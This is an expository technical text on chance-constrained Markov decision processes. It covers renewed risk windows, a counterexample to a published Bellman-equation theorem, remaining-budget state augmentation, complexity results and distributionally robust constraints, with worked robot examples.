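The agent never uses up its permitted risk, because the count restarts at each step. The goal is to find the best stationary policy that meets this constraint, with discounted rewards.

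For the crashing robot, a stationary policy is a probability q of going fast while the robot is running. With T = 3 and δ = 0.1, the constraint is (1 − 0.1q)³ ≥ 0.9, so q can be at most 0.345. The table compares the policy with q = 0.345 to the best policy under the infinite constraint and the best policy for T = 1, where the robot may always go fast. All three use δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

| Constraint | Best policy | Expected reward | Crashed after 3 moves | After 30 moves | Ever |
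|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole future | One fast move, then always slow | 11.1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Next 3 moves, renewed | Fast with probability 0.345 | 12.9 | 10% | 65.1% | 100% |
| Next move, renewed | Always fast | 15.8 | 27.1% | 95.8% | 100% |

A renewed constraint allows eventual failure to be certain, but it limits how soon failure can be expected. The agent survives each block of T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, so on average it completes at least (1 − δ)/δ blocks before failing. For T = 3 and δ = 0.1, that is 9 blocks, or 27 steps. Someone who replaces a machine every few years may find this limit more useful than a permanent guarantee. The renewed constraint can also remain feasible under persistent noise, when no infinite-horizon guarantee is possible.

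The renewed constraint, however, must hold from every safe state. If a vehicle can be in a safe state but so close to an obstacle that no action keeps its risk below δ, no policy satisfies the constraint. The designer then has to shrink the safe set until the agent can meet the constraint from every state left in it.

### The Bellman equation of Shen and colleagues

Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the optimal policy afterwards. Let P\*(s, a) be the probability that it then stays safe for the next T steps, counting the step on which it takes a. Theorem 1 of Shen and colleagues states that the optimal value V\*(s) is the solution of a separate problem in each state. The agent chooses a probability distribution μ over actions to

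maximise the average of Q\*(s, a) under μ,

subject to: the average of P\*(s, a) under μ is at least 1 − δ.

They call this the Bellman equation for chance-constrained MDPs. It has no survival bit or risk allowance, so it would be much simpler than the recursions in the earlier sections.

We can check the equation on the crashing robot with T = 3. The robot's best stationary policy is worth 12.90, so a fast move now is worth 3 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 12.90 ≈ 13.45 and a slow move is worth 1 + 0.9 × 12.90 ≈ 12.61. The probability of surviving the next three moves is 0.839 after a fast move and 0.932 after a slow one. Because fast moves are worth more, the equation selects them with the highest probability that keeps average survival at or above 0.9, which is 0.345, and this is the right policy here.

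A robot with a clock can do better by repeating the cycle fast, slow, slow. Every window of three moves then contains exactly one fast move and has a risk of 10%, and the expected reward is 13.2. The theorem applies only to stationary policies, so it does not cover this cyclic policy.

### Testing the equation on the A–B example

In the A–B example, the agent has a 5% risk of failure on the way to B. At B, it chooses between a cautious action and a risky one that earns 1 and fails 10% of the time. To fit the example to a task with no end, we assume that the agent rests safely for ever after B. We set T = 2 and δ = 0.1.

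The window that starts at A covers both the move to B and the action taken there. If the agent takes the risky action with probability q, the constraint at A is

0.95 × (1 − 0.1q) ≥ 0.9,

so q can again be at most 0.526. The constraint at B is 1 − 0.1q ≥ 0.9, which holds for every q. The best permitted policy therefore has q = 0.526, and V\*(B) = 0.526.

In the one-state problem at B, the risky action has Q\* = 1 and P\* = 0.9, and the cautious action has Q\* = 0 and P\* = 1. The risky action meets the requirement of 0.9 on its own, so the solution is to take it with probability 1, which gives a value of 1. Under the theorem, this value should equal V\*(B), but V\*(B) is 0.526. An agent that followed the equation would fail in 14.5% of the windows that start at A.

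The argument breaks down in the proof of Theorem 1, in Appendix B of the paper. Shen and colleagues assume that some distribution at a state s satisfies the one-state constraint and earns more than V\*(s). They then build a new policy that uses this distribution at s and follows the old policy everywhere else, and conclude that the new policy is permitted and better, contradicting the optimality of the old one. But they check the safety constraint only at s, and the new policy also changes the risk at every state from which the agent can reach s before its window closes. Here, changing the policy at B breaks the constraint at A. The published conference version has the same proof.

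A second gap of the same kind arises because P\*(s, a) is calculated as if the agent returns to the old policy after one step, but the new policy applies on every visit to s. If the agent comes back to s within T steps, its true risk may be higher than the risk checked in the proof. This gap trapped the learning algorithm in Lee and colleagues' example, where heading left once was acceptable but heading left on every visit was not.

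The A–B example satisfies every assumption of the theorem. Shen and colleagues allow discrete states and actions. They require a closed and bounded set of actions, continuous rewards, zero probability of landing exactly on the boundary of the safe set, and a next state that is a continuous function of the state, the action and a noise variable with a density. The last condition holds if the noise falls into one of three separate intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, because a function can take different values on separate intervals and still be continuous. The agent fails on its way from A if the noise is in the first interval, and the risky action fails if the noise is in either of the first two.

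The equation cannot serve as a recursion even if the constraint binds only in states that the agent can reach from its starting point. The equation is then correct for an agent that starts at B, which may always take the risky action. But for an agent that starts at A, it still gives the wrong action at B.

The problem remains when the states are continuous. Suppose the move from A ends at a random point in an interval, and the agent has the same two actions at each point. Changing the policy at a single point has no effect on the risk at A, because the agent lands there with probability zero. The proof's new policy is therefore permitted, and the best value from any given point is 1. But no permitted policy achieves this value at every point, since that would mean taking the risky action everywhere. So the optimal policy that the theorem refers to, one that is best from every state, does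 not exist.

### What the equation does establish

Half of the theorem is correct, in that the solution of the one-state problem is never below V\*(s), because the optimal policy is a candidate in that problem. At B, this gives an upper bound of 1, while the true value is 0.526.

The full equation holds for T = 1, because the window closes before the agent acts again. Each state then has its own individual constraint, which the agent's actions in other states cannot affect. The equation also holds for δ = 0, because if every permitted action in every safe state is certain to lead to a safe state, the agent stays safe for ever however it combines those actions. The gap therefore does not affect Theorem 3 of the paper, by which some deterministic policy is optimal when δ = 0.

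For longer windows and positive δ, the argument works in states that the agent cannot reach from any safe state, including the state itself, within T − 1 moves. In all other states the equation can fail, as it does at B, though it may still give the right answer, as it does for the crashing robot. To cover every case, a recursion would have to track the remaining risk allowance of each open window, up to T − 1 of them. At B, the window that began at A is still open and has an allowance of 5.26%.

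Even where the equation holds, it also does not provide a way to find a policy. Q\* and P\* both depend on the optimal policy, so for T above 1 a designer would need to know that policy before solving the one-state problems.

### From many actions to two

A distribution over a continuous range of actions is hard to optimise. Shen and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that the agent only needs to choose between two actions in each state by tossing a biased coin, which they call a flipping-based policy. For a fixed state, each action corresponds to a point whose horizontal coordinate is its failure probability 1 − P\*(s, a) and whose vertical coordinate is its value Q\*(s, a). Distributions over actions fill the convex hull of these points, so two actions are enough for the same reason that two policies were enough in a mixture. However, the agent now tosses a coin in each state instead of once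 at the start.

The argument is correct for the one-state problem, in which there is only one constraint. To conclude that a flipping-based policy is optimal for the whole task, Shen and colleagues rely on Theorem 1. With overlapping windows, a single state can face several constraints, and two actions may then be too few. Keep A, T = 2 and δ = 0.1 as before, and give the agent three actions at B:

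- The cautious action earns nothing and never fails.
- The hasty action earns 3 and fails at once with probability 0.2.
- The delayed action earns 1 and leads to a state C, where the next move fails with probability 0.1.

The window from A closes after the agent's action at B, so it counts failures of the hasty action but not failures at C. It limits the hasty action to a probability of 5/19, or about 26%. The window from B counts both, and requires

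0.2 × P(hasty) + 0.1 × P(delayed) ≤ 0.1.

The best policy chooses the hasty action with probability 5/19, the delayed action with probability 9/19 and the cautious action with probability 5/19, which earns 24/19, or about 1.26. A policy that uses only two of the actions can earn at most 1. For T = 1, each state has a single constraint, and two actions always suffice.

### A point between two obstacles

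Shen and colleagues illustrate flipping-based policies with a point that moves from (0, 0) to a goal at (15, 15) under random disturbances. Two circular danger zones of radius 2.5 lie on the way, with a gap of about 0.6 between them. The reward increases as the point gets closer to the goal and is summed over the run. The researchers trained deterministic policies with different safety margins around the zones, and estimated each policy's violation probability and mean reward in five sets of 1,000 simulations.

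At a violation probability of 17%, the deterministic policy earned a mean reward of 0.87 and the flipping-based policy 1.83. The direct route through the gap has a violation probability of about 22%, so a deterministic policy with a limit of 17% has to go around the zones. The flipping-based policy sometimes goes through the gap and offsets the risk by taking a more cautious detour the rest of the time. Once the limit reaches about 22%, the deterministic policy can also go through the gap, and the flipping-based policy loses its advantage.

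The example shows how much randomization can gain when there is a jump between a safe route and a risky one. It does not test the Bellman equation, because the constraint covers a single run of fixed length from one starting point and is not renewed during it. The two policies and their weights come from a linear program that averages the rewards and violation probabilities of complete runs. Those averages describe a policy drawn once at the start, as in the mixtures of the exact method, rather than a random choice whose probabilities depend on the state.

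## Limits on total cost: carrying the remaining budget

Some failures build up gradually instead of happening when the agent enters an unsafe state. A power line survives a brief overload but not hours of it, and a project can absorb one delay but not ten. For such cases a designer can give each step a cost c(s, a) between 0 and 1 and limit the probability that the total exceeds a budget d:

P(Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ.

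The discount factor γ may be 1 when episodes have a fixed length. The chance constraint limits the share of episodes whose total cost goes over budget, whereas the expected cumulative constraint limits the average of that total.

### What the agent has to remember

Suppose each slip costs the slipping robot 1 and its budget of 1 must hold with certainty (δ = 0), so it may slip at most once per episode. The best policy is to go fast until the first slip and slowly afterwards. On average, the robot makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 fast moves and earns 3 + 2 × 2.71 = 8.42.

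A Markov policy cannot do this, because a robot that is on its path before the third move may have slipped on the first and recovered. The best Markov policy goes fast, goes fast again if the robot is still on the path, and then goes slowly, which earns 3 + 2.8 + 1 = 6.8. The survival bit does not help, because it is 1 after either no slips or one slip.

The missing information is the remaining budget b, which is d minus the costs so far. Earlier costs affect the final outcome only through b, so the current state, b and the time together form the state of an MDP. In the robot's original task, any slip was a failure, so the budget started at 0 and could only be intact or overspent, which is what the survival bit records.

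The robot becomes more careful as its budget shrinks, but in other problems a small budget calls for more risk. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) gives an example with a budget of 5. The first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between an action that costs 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. If the first step cost 1, the fixed cost of 3 keeps the total within budget. If it cost 3, only the gamble can succeed, although it costs more on average. Adapting in this way succeeds with probability 3/4, while always taking the same action succeeds with probability 1/2.

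### The violation-probability table

Lu and Yi, in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, calculate the risk of a given policy with a table. The entry q(s, b, h) is the probability that the budget runs out by the horizon H, starting in state s at time h with a remaining budget of b. The budget is a whole number, and −1 means that the agent has overspent. If the policy takes action a = π_h(s, b), at a charge of w_h(s, a), then

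q(s, b, H) = 1 if b < 0, and 0 otherwise,

q(s, b, h) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b − w_h(s, a), h + 1).

Any budget below zero is set to −1 and stays there. The recursion is correct because the current state and action determine the next state's probabilities, and the current budget and the charge determine the next budget.

The robot's charge depends on whether it slips, so we subtract it once the outcome is known. A slip has the same probability on and off the path, so we can also leave out s. For a fast move, the recursion becomes

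q(b, h) = 0.9 q(b, h + 1) + 0.1 q(b − 1, h + 1).

If the robot always goes fast, the table is as follows.

| Moves made | Budget 1 | Budget 0 | Overspent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.271 | 1 |

The robot overspends in 2.8% of episodes with a budget of 1 and in 27.1% with a budget of 0. The second figure is the joint risk found earlier for always going fast.

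To find the best policy, we can treat an overspent budget as an unsafe state and reuse the exact method for joint constraints, with a bonus of λ for finishing within budget. At λ = 21, the recursion gives a policy that fails with probability exactly 1%, so that policy is optimal for a 1% bound. The robot always goes fast before its first slip and after its second, when it can no longer earn the bonus. The table shows what it does after one slip.

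| Risk bound | After one slip | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slow on all later moves | 8.42 |
| 1% | Fast on the second move, slow on the third | 8.64 |
| 2.8% | Fast on all later moves | 9 |

### Rounding without losing safety

Discounted costs are rarely whole numbers, and a task without end has infinitely many of them. Lu and Yi therefore set aside a small part τ of the budget for the distant future and stop counting at

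H = log(1/((1 − γ)τ))/(1 − γ), rounded up.

Each later step costs at most 1 before discounting, so the costs from step H onwards total at most γᴴ/(1 − γ), which is at most τ. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, H is 47.

They then measure the budget in units of size η. The initial budget is (d − τ)/η, rounded down, and the charge w_h(s, a) is γʰc(s, a)/η, rounded up. If an episode passes this rounded test, then

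true cost before H ≤ η × (sum of the charges) ≤ η × (initial budget) ≤ d − τ.

The costs after H add at most τ, so the true total is at most d. Every episode that breaks the original limit therefore also fails the rounded test, and the probability in the table is never too low.

The table's failure probability can be much too high, however. Suppose γ = 0.9, d = 0.5, τ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, and a policy incurs a cost of 0.001 at every step. Its true total cost is 0.01, a fiftieth of the limit. But each of the first 47 costs rounds up to a full unit, and the initial budget is only 40 units, so the table gives a failure probability of 100%. With η = 0.001, the budget is 400 units and the policy passes. Lu and Yi show that the rounded test can fail only episodes whose true cost exceeds d − τ − Hη, so the unit η has to be small compared with 1/H.

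### When the budget must hold with certainty

Wachi and colleagues list the case δ = 0 as a separate formulation, Problem 5 in their survey. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, solve it by adding the remaining budget z to the state, without rounding. It starts at d and changes according to

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ))/γ.

Dividing by γ expresses the remaining budget in terms of costs at the next step. If d = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that incurs a cost of 0.5 on its first step has 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 left, because a cost of 0.56 one step later is discounted to 0.5. The update rule is the same at every step, so calculating the budget does not require keeping track of the time step.

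Their agent minimises a task cost, which they replace with infinity whenever z is negative. Any policy with a finite expected cost then has zero probability of overspending. For computation, they replace infinity with a large number n and prove that the optimal values approach those of the original problem as n grows. A finite penalty may be too small to enforce the limit. For the slipping robot, a single penalty of 21 for overspending still leaves a 1% risk, and removing that risk requires a penalty of at least 22.

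In practice, n can also be too large. On a simulated double pendulum with a safety budget of 40, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems in training. Hiding z from the agent in the same task made it leave much of its budget unused and perform worse. Hiding z made little difference on a simpler pendulum, because every run started from nearly the same position and had a similar budget left at each moment.

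On the simpler pendulum, none of the trained policies' 500 test runs (100 for each of five training seeds) went over budget. This does not prove the risk is zero, and a few runs did exceed the budget in a harder navigation task.

Because the budget is part of the state, one trained policy can work for several budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained policies on random budgets between 5 and 100, then tested them successfully on budgets of 40 and 80.

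### Quantiles and value-at-risk

In finance, the same requirement usually appears as a limit on value-at-risk. The value-at-risk at level 1 − δ is the smallest budget B for which

P(total cost ≤ B) ≥ 1 − δ.

The value-at-risk at level 1 − δ is the (1 − δ) quantile of the cost. It is at most d exactly when the chance constraint with budget d holds, so requiring a value-at-risk of at most d permits the same policies as the chance constraint. If the slipping robot always goes fast, it slips at most once in 97.2% of episodes and at most twice in 99.9%. Its value-at-risk is therefore 1 at the 95% level and 2 at the 99% level, so a budget of 1 is enough for δ = 5% but not for δ = 1%.

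A designer who has fixed δ may want to know the smallest budget that some policy can stay within. Haase and Kiefer find this budget, called the quantile, by binary search, checking one budget at a time. They prove that the number of checks is polynomial in the length of the problem's description, so finding the quantile is about as hard as checking one budget.

### The size of the table

Each state now needs an entry for every combination of time and budget level. The main theorem of Lu and Yi, which concerns learning from samples, sets both η and τ to at most (1 − γ)/128. For γ = 0.99 and d = 1, this requires at least 12,801 budget levels and 1,407 time steps, or about 18 million entries per state. With two such constraints, the agent must track every combination of the two budgets, which takes about 230 billion entries per state.

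A limit on expected cost avoids the need for a large table. By Markov's inequality, keeping the average total at or below δd guarantees the chance constraint. Lu and Yi compared the two constraints on a simulated power network with a battery, where the total overload could exceed 0.3 with probability at most 15%. With the true model known, the best mixture of policies under the limit on expected cost earned 4.455, and the best of their candidate policies under the chance constraint earned 4.464. That gain of about 0.2% would hardly justify a large table, but the gain is larger for the slipping robot. For a budget of 1 and δ = 1%, the chance constraint is P(two or more slips) ≤ 1%. Guaranteeing this by Markov's inequality means allowing at most 0.02 expected slips, which limits the robot to a reward of 3.4 instead of 8.64.

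### How hard the problem is

The table method is pseudo-polynomial, meaning its running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers but not in the number of digits. For example, a budget of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write but creates about a million budget levels. *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2011) proves a pseudo-polynomial running time for whole-number rewards over a finite horizon. In that problem, the agent maximises its expected reward subject to a required probability of reaching a target total. The method adds the running total to the state and solves a linear program. The optimal policy may have to randomize.

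They also argue that probably no polynomial-time method exists, because even deciding whether some policy reaches the target with the required probability is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield efficient algorithms for many other problems that have no known ones, such as the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. Their result covers policies that use the whole history, the state and running total, or the state alone, each with or without randomization.

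The proof turns a knapsack problem into an MDP. Packing an item of value v and weight w earns v, but the agent survives with probability 2⁻ʷ. These probabilities multiply, so requiring a survival probability of at least 2⁻ᵂ limits the total weight to W. The construction is compact only if probabilities can be written as powers, because 2⁻ʷ takes about w digits as an ordinary binary fraction, and knapsack problems with weights written out at that length are easy to solve.

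Haase and Kiefer prove hardness without this shortcut. They write costs and budgets in binary and probabilities as ordinary fractions, and ask whether the total cost meets a condition with at least a given probability. Their policies are deterministic and may use the cost so far. Deterministic policies are enough because randomization cannot raise the best achievable probability.

| Model | Complexity |
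|---|---|
| Fixed policy, no repeated states | PP-complete |
| Fixed policy, repeated states allowed | In PSPACE |
| Choice of actions, no repeated states | PSPACE-complete |
| Choice of actions, repeated states allowed | EXP-complete |

PP contains every problem in NP, PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, and EXP is the class solvable in exponential time. "Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. Even checking a policy is hard (first row). If 50 steps have possible costs of 1, 2, 4 and so on, each incurred with probability 1/2, there are 2⁵⁰ possible totals. The hardness results in the first and third rows hold even for a single upper limit on the total. An episode of fixed length has no repeated states once the state includes the time. The hardness proof for the last row needs more complicated conditions, such as a total of exactly 100,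 and Haase and Kiefer left the case of a single limit open.

The problem remains hard when the budget must hold with certainty. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies budgets that the agent must never exceed. It allows negative costs, such as refuelling. When costs cannot be negative, the constraint is the same as the case δ = 0. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even with one state, two actions, and deterministic integer costs and rewards that may change from step to step. Randomization does not help, because for every random policy there is a deterministic one that is at least as good. With two budgets, even finding a policy that stays within both is NP-hard. The problem becomes tractable when the costs have few enough digits, because few different totals are then possible.

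### Why a safe set is easier

For a finite MDP with a safe set, the survival bit at most doubles the number of states, so a linear program finds the best randomized policy in polynomial time, even if the numbers are written in binary. This also holds for some tasks that never end. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) considers sets that the agent can never leave after entering. The probability of ever entering such a set equals the expected long-run fraction of time spent in it, so a limit on that probability is an ordinary constraint on a long-run average.

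This result requires randomization. Suppose an agent is equally likely to arrive in any of n states, and a risky action in state i earns vᵢ and fails with probability wᵢ. Finding the best deterministic policy is a knapsack problem, because the agent must choose a set of states in which to take the risk, and their wᵢ can add up to at most nδ. A randomized policy can take the risk only part of the time in one state, which is like packing a fraction of an item. The agent can then take risks in order of reward per unit of risk, highest first, until it reaches the bound, as in the example with states B and C.

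Randomization does not remove the difficulty when the constraint limits a total cost. Lu and Yi prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even if all transitions are known and deterministic. In their construction, the agent passes a row of items and packs or skips each one, with the values as rewards and the weights as costs. A random policy would pack everything with probability δ and the best selection within the weight limit otherwise, so its expected value is

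δ × (value of all items) + (1 − δ) × (value of the best selection).

Computing this optimum would let us work out the value of the best selection, so the problem is NP-hard for randomized policies too.

### Approximate solutions

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives an efficient method for finding nearly optimal deterministic policies that exactly satisfy either a single limit on expected cost or a budget that must hold with certainty. The method rounds rewards instead of costs, and the state includes the reward the agent still has to earn. It does not cover chance constraints, for which even finding a permitted policy is NP-hard. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) covers chance constraints over a finite horizon, but only under a restriction on the transitions.

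Allowing a small violation makes more problems tractable. McMahan and Zhu round costs so that they never overestimate the total, the opposite of Lu and Yi's choice. This rejects no permitted policy, so the agent earns at least the optimal reward, but it may exceed the budget by up to a chosen ε. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the largest cost is not too large compared with the budget or the size of the problem. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends this kind of guarantee to chance constraints, with no loss of reward and a violation of at most ε. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can give a better guarantee in general.

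## When the chance lies in an unknown model

In the problems so far, the randomness comes from events during an episode, such as a slip or a gust. The term "chance-constrained MDP" is also used for problems in which the model itself is uncertain. The rewards, costs or transition probabilities are drawn before the agent starts and then stay fixed. A policy's expected cost depends on which model is drawn, and the constraint requires it to stay within a limit with high probability over the draw.

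The idea goes back to Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, and to their earlier conference paper, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*. They look for the policy with the largest y that satisfies

P(expected discounted reward ≥ y) ≥ p,

where the probability is over models. With p = 0.95, y is the 5th percentile of the expected reward. The usual alternative was to plan for the worst model in a given set, which Delage and Mannor found too cautious.

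### Two kinds of chance

Suppose a robot's designer has 100 equally likely models of the robot and two policies to choose from. The steady policy crashes the robot in 1% of episodes, whichever model is true. The all-or-nothing policy never crashes it under 99 of the models and always crashes it under the last one. Both policies have an average crash probability of 1% over the models. A constraint can distinguish them by requiring expected crashes per episode to stay within a limit with a given confidence over the models.

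| Limit on expected crashes | Required confidence | Steady policy | All-or-nothing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99% | Permitted | Permitted |
| 0.005 | 99% | Forbidden | Permitted |
| 0.02 | 99.5% | Permitted | Forbidden |

Xu and Mannor suggest imagining many identical machines that share the same unknown parameters. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, the steady policy causes about ten crashes. The all-or-nothing policy causes none with probability 99% and 1,000 with probability 1%. A large fleet averages out the luck of single episodes, but not an error in the model, because every robot shares it. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore recommend this kind of constraint for totals over many cases, such as the inventory cost of many relief items. It is less suitable for a single mission, where the luck of that one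 episode also matters. The constraint also doesn't limit how badly a policy may do under the models excluded from its guarantee.

A problem with an unknown model can still fall outside this group. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, the transition probabilities are unknown, but the constraint limits the probability of exceeding the budget in an episode under the one true model.

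The model is drawn only once, and this also affects the probabilities. In an example from *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026), a process stays in its first state at each move with an unknown probability X, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If X is drawn once, the process is still there after ten moves with probability 1/11, the average of X¹⁰. If X is redrawn at each move, that probability is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

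### One limit at a time

The problem is easiest when the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are random. For a discounted task, the occupancy measure is

τ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

These weights sum to 1 and satisfy linear equations like those for finite episodes. If r is the vector of rewards for all state-action pairs, then τ′r, the sum of τ(s, a) r(s, a), is the expected discounted reward times 1 − γ. It is an average reward per step. The individual version sets K limits, each with its own probability:

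P(τ′rₖ ≥ ξₖ) ≥ pₖ for k = 1, …, K.

A limit on a cost has the same form, with the cost as a negative reward.

Take one of these limits and suppose that r is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Then τ′r is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is also Gaussian, with mean τ′μ and variance τ′Στ. Its standard deviation is ‖Σ^{1/2}τ‖, the length of the vector Σ^{1/2}τ. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns the constraint into

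P(Z ≥ (ξ − τ′μ)/‖Σ^{1/2}τ‖) ≥ p,

where Z is a standard normal variable. Let Φ be its distribution function. The inequality holds exactly when the fraction is at most Φ⁻¹(1 − p), which equals −Φ⁻¹(p). Multiplying out gives

τ′μ − Φ⁻¹(p) ‖Σ^{1/2}τ‖ ≥ ξ.

The average reward must therefore exceed the limit by Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations, or 1.645 for p = 0.95. By the triangle inequality, the standard deviation for a weighted average of two occupancy measures is at most the same weighted average of their standard deviations. If p ≥ 1/2, Φ⁻¹(p) is not negative, so any weighted average of two permitted measures is also permitted and the constraint is convex. It is a second-order cone constraint, which standard software handles efficiently.

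For example, a cleaning robot chooses each day between two floors. The daily reward on each floor is an unknown constant with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and the two are independent. If the robot always cleans the same floor, its average reward is at least 10 − 1.645 × 4 = 3.42 with 95% confidence. If it divides its time equally, the standard deviation falls to 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 and this bound rises to 5.35. With p = 0.05, dividing its time lowers the bound instead. Always cleaning one floor gives an average reward of at least 16.58 with probability 5%, while the equal split gives only 14.65. If the reward must reach 16, the robot may therefore clean either floor alone but may not split its time equally, so the set of permitted policies is no longer convex.

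The guarantee covers the expected reward under each model. If the robot tosses a coin on the first day and then stays on the chosen floor, it has the same occupancy measure and the same guarantee of 5.35 as if it tossed a coin every day. But its actual reward is as uncertain as if it had picked a floor without the coin.

In *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022) let a policy depend on past states and actions, but not on the rewards received. A robot that sees its rewards could also learn from them, by trying each floor once and keeping to the better one. Its average reward after the first two days would be at least 6.96 with 95% confidence. The cone constraint suits problems where the designer has to fix the policy in advance or the agent does not observe its rewards.

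### When the distribution is only roughly known

The Gaussian assumption can be hard to justify. The distributionally robust version requires the constraint to hold for every distribution F in a given set D, called the ambiguity set:

P_F(τ′r ≥ ξ) ≥ p for every F in D.

Nguyen and colleagues show that for several kinds of set the cone constraint keeps its form, with a larger number κ in place of Φ⁻¹(p). If only the mean and covariance are known, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality gives κ = √(p/(1 − p)). This κ grows by a factor of √δ₀ if the covariance can be as large as δ₀Σ.

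Another kind of set contains all distributions within a given distance of a reference distribution. One such distance is the variation distance, the total absolute difference between two densities. A distance of 0.02 allows 1% of the probability to move anywhere, so the constraint must hold with probability 96% under the Gaussian reference to guarantee 95% across the set. The table shows these margins applied to the robot that divides its time equally between the floors.

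| What the designer knows | κ for p = 0.95 | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| The rewards are Gaussian | 1.64 | 5.35 |
| They are within a variation distance of 0.02 of that Gaussian | 1.75 | 5.05 |
| Only their means and covariance | 4.36 | −2.33 |

The large margin in the last row covers distributions such as one in which the average reward is 4.36 standard deviations below its mean with probability 5% and slightly above it otherwise. A designer who can rule out such cases can use a much smaller margin. Nguyen and colleagues also build a set of distributions around observed data using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The resulting problem has whole-number variables as well as cone constraints, so it is harder to solve.

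Xia, Liu and Lisser (2023), in *Distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process with Kullback-Leibler divergence*, use another measure of closeness and again raise the probability required of the reference distribution. They tested the method on a problem in which an agent decides whether to repair a machine that ages through ten states. The limits on operating and quality costs each had to hold with probability 80%. With the largest ambiguity set, of radius 0.5, each limit therefore had to hold with probability about 99.3% under the Gaussian reference distribution. For every radius from 0.01 to 0.5, the best policy always repaired the machine in the last three states.

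### All limits together

The joint version has one probability for all K limits:

P(τ′rₖ ≥ ξₖ for all k = 1, …, K) ≥ p.

"Joint" here means across the constraints in a list, not across the steps of an episode. As with time steps, the probability that all the constraints hold depends on how much their failures overlap, so the designer has to specify how the constraints depend on each other.

Xia and colleagues assume that the rows are independent. They give each limit its own probability yₖ and require y₁ × y₂ × … × y_K ≥ p. This is like allocating risk among time steps, except that the risk is divided among the limits. For Gaussian rewards, each margin is Φ⁻¹(yₖ) times a standard deviation that depends on τ. Since the algorithm has to choose both factors, the problem is not convex. Their algorithm alternates between solving for τ with the yₖ fixed and improving the yₖ with τ fixed. It can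 stop at a solution that is not the best. In their tests of the joint version, the radius of the ambiguity set was at most 0.0001, which changes the required probabilities by at most about half a percentage point. The tests therefore show that the algorithm runs, but provide little evidence of how much robustness worsens the objective value.

Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser (2025), in *Convex Approximations of Random Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, allow dependence by means of a copula, a function that combines the probabilities of separate events into the probability that all of them occur. The Gumbel–Hougaard copula is

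C(u₁, …, u_K) = exp(−[(−ln u₁)^θ + … + (−ln u_K)^θ]^{1/θ}), with θ ≥ 1.

For θ = 1 it is the product of the uₖ, which is independence. As θ grows, it approaches the smallest uₖ, which means that the limits tend to fail together. To reach a joint probability of p, the designer can require limit k to hold with probability

uₖ = p^(yₖ^{1/θ}), where the shares yₖ ≥ 0 add up to 1.

Putting these values into the formula gives exactly p, so the joint constraint becomes K individual constraints with adjustable probabilities. The next table shows two limits with equal shares and p = 0.9.

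| θ | Probability required for each limit | Joint probability if the limits are in fact independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9% | 90% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 86.2% |
| 10 | 90.6% | 82.2% |

Overestimating θ can nearly double the probability of breaking a limit, from 10% to 17.8% in the last row. The copula also cannot represent limits that tend to fail under different models, as when a machine that is cheap to run is expensive to repair. θ generally varies with the policy, because τ determines which uncertain costs enter each total, but Varagapriya and colleagues assume it is the same for every policy.

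### Upper and lower bounds for a queue

Varagapriya and colleagues bound the optimal cost from above and below without assuming a known distribution for the costs. For the upper bound, they replace each individual constraint with a stricter one based on Chebyshev's, Hoeffding's or Bernstein's inequality. The Chebyshev version needs only means and covariances. The other two need independent costs with known means and ranges. In the Chebyshev and Hoeffding versions, they also replace the part of each margin that depends on τ with its largest possible value. The function of yₖ is then multiplied by a constant instead of a term in τ, which makes the problem convex.

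The lower bound comes from a linear program. If a cost exceeds its limit with probability at most 1 − p, and never by more than m, then its mean exceeds the limit by at most (1 − p)m. Every permitted policy satisfies this weaker condition, so the minimum cost under it cannot be above the true optimum.

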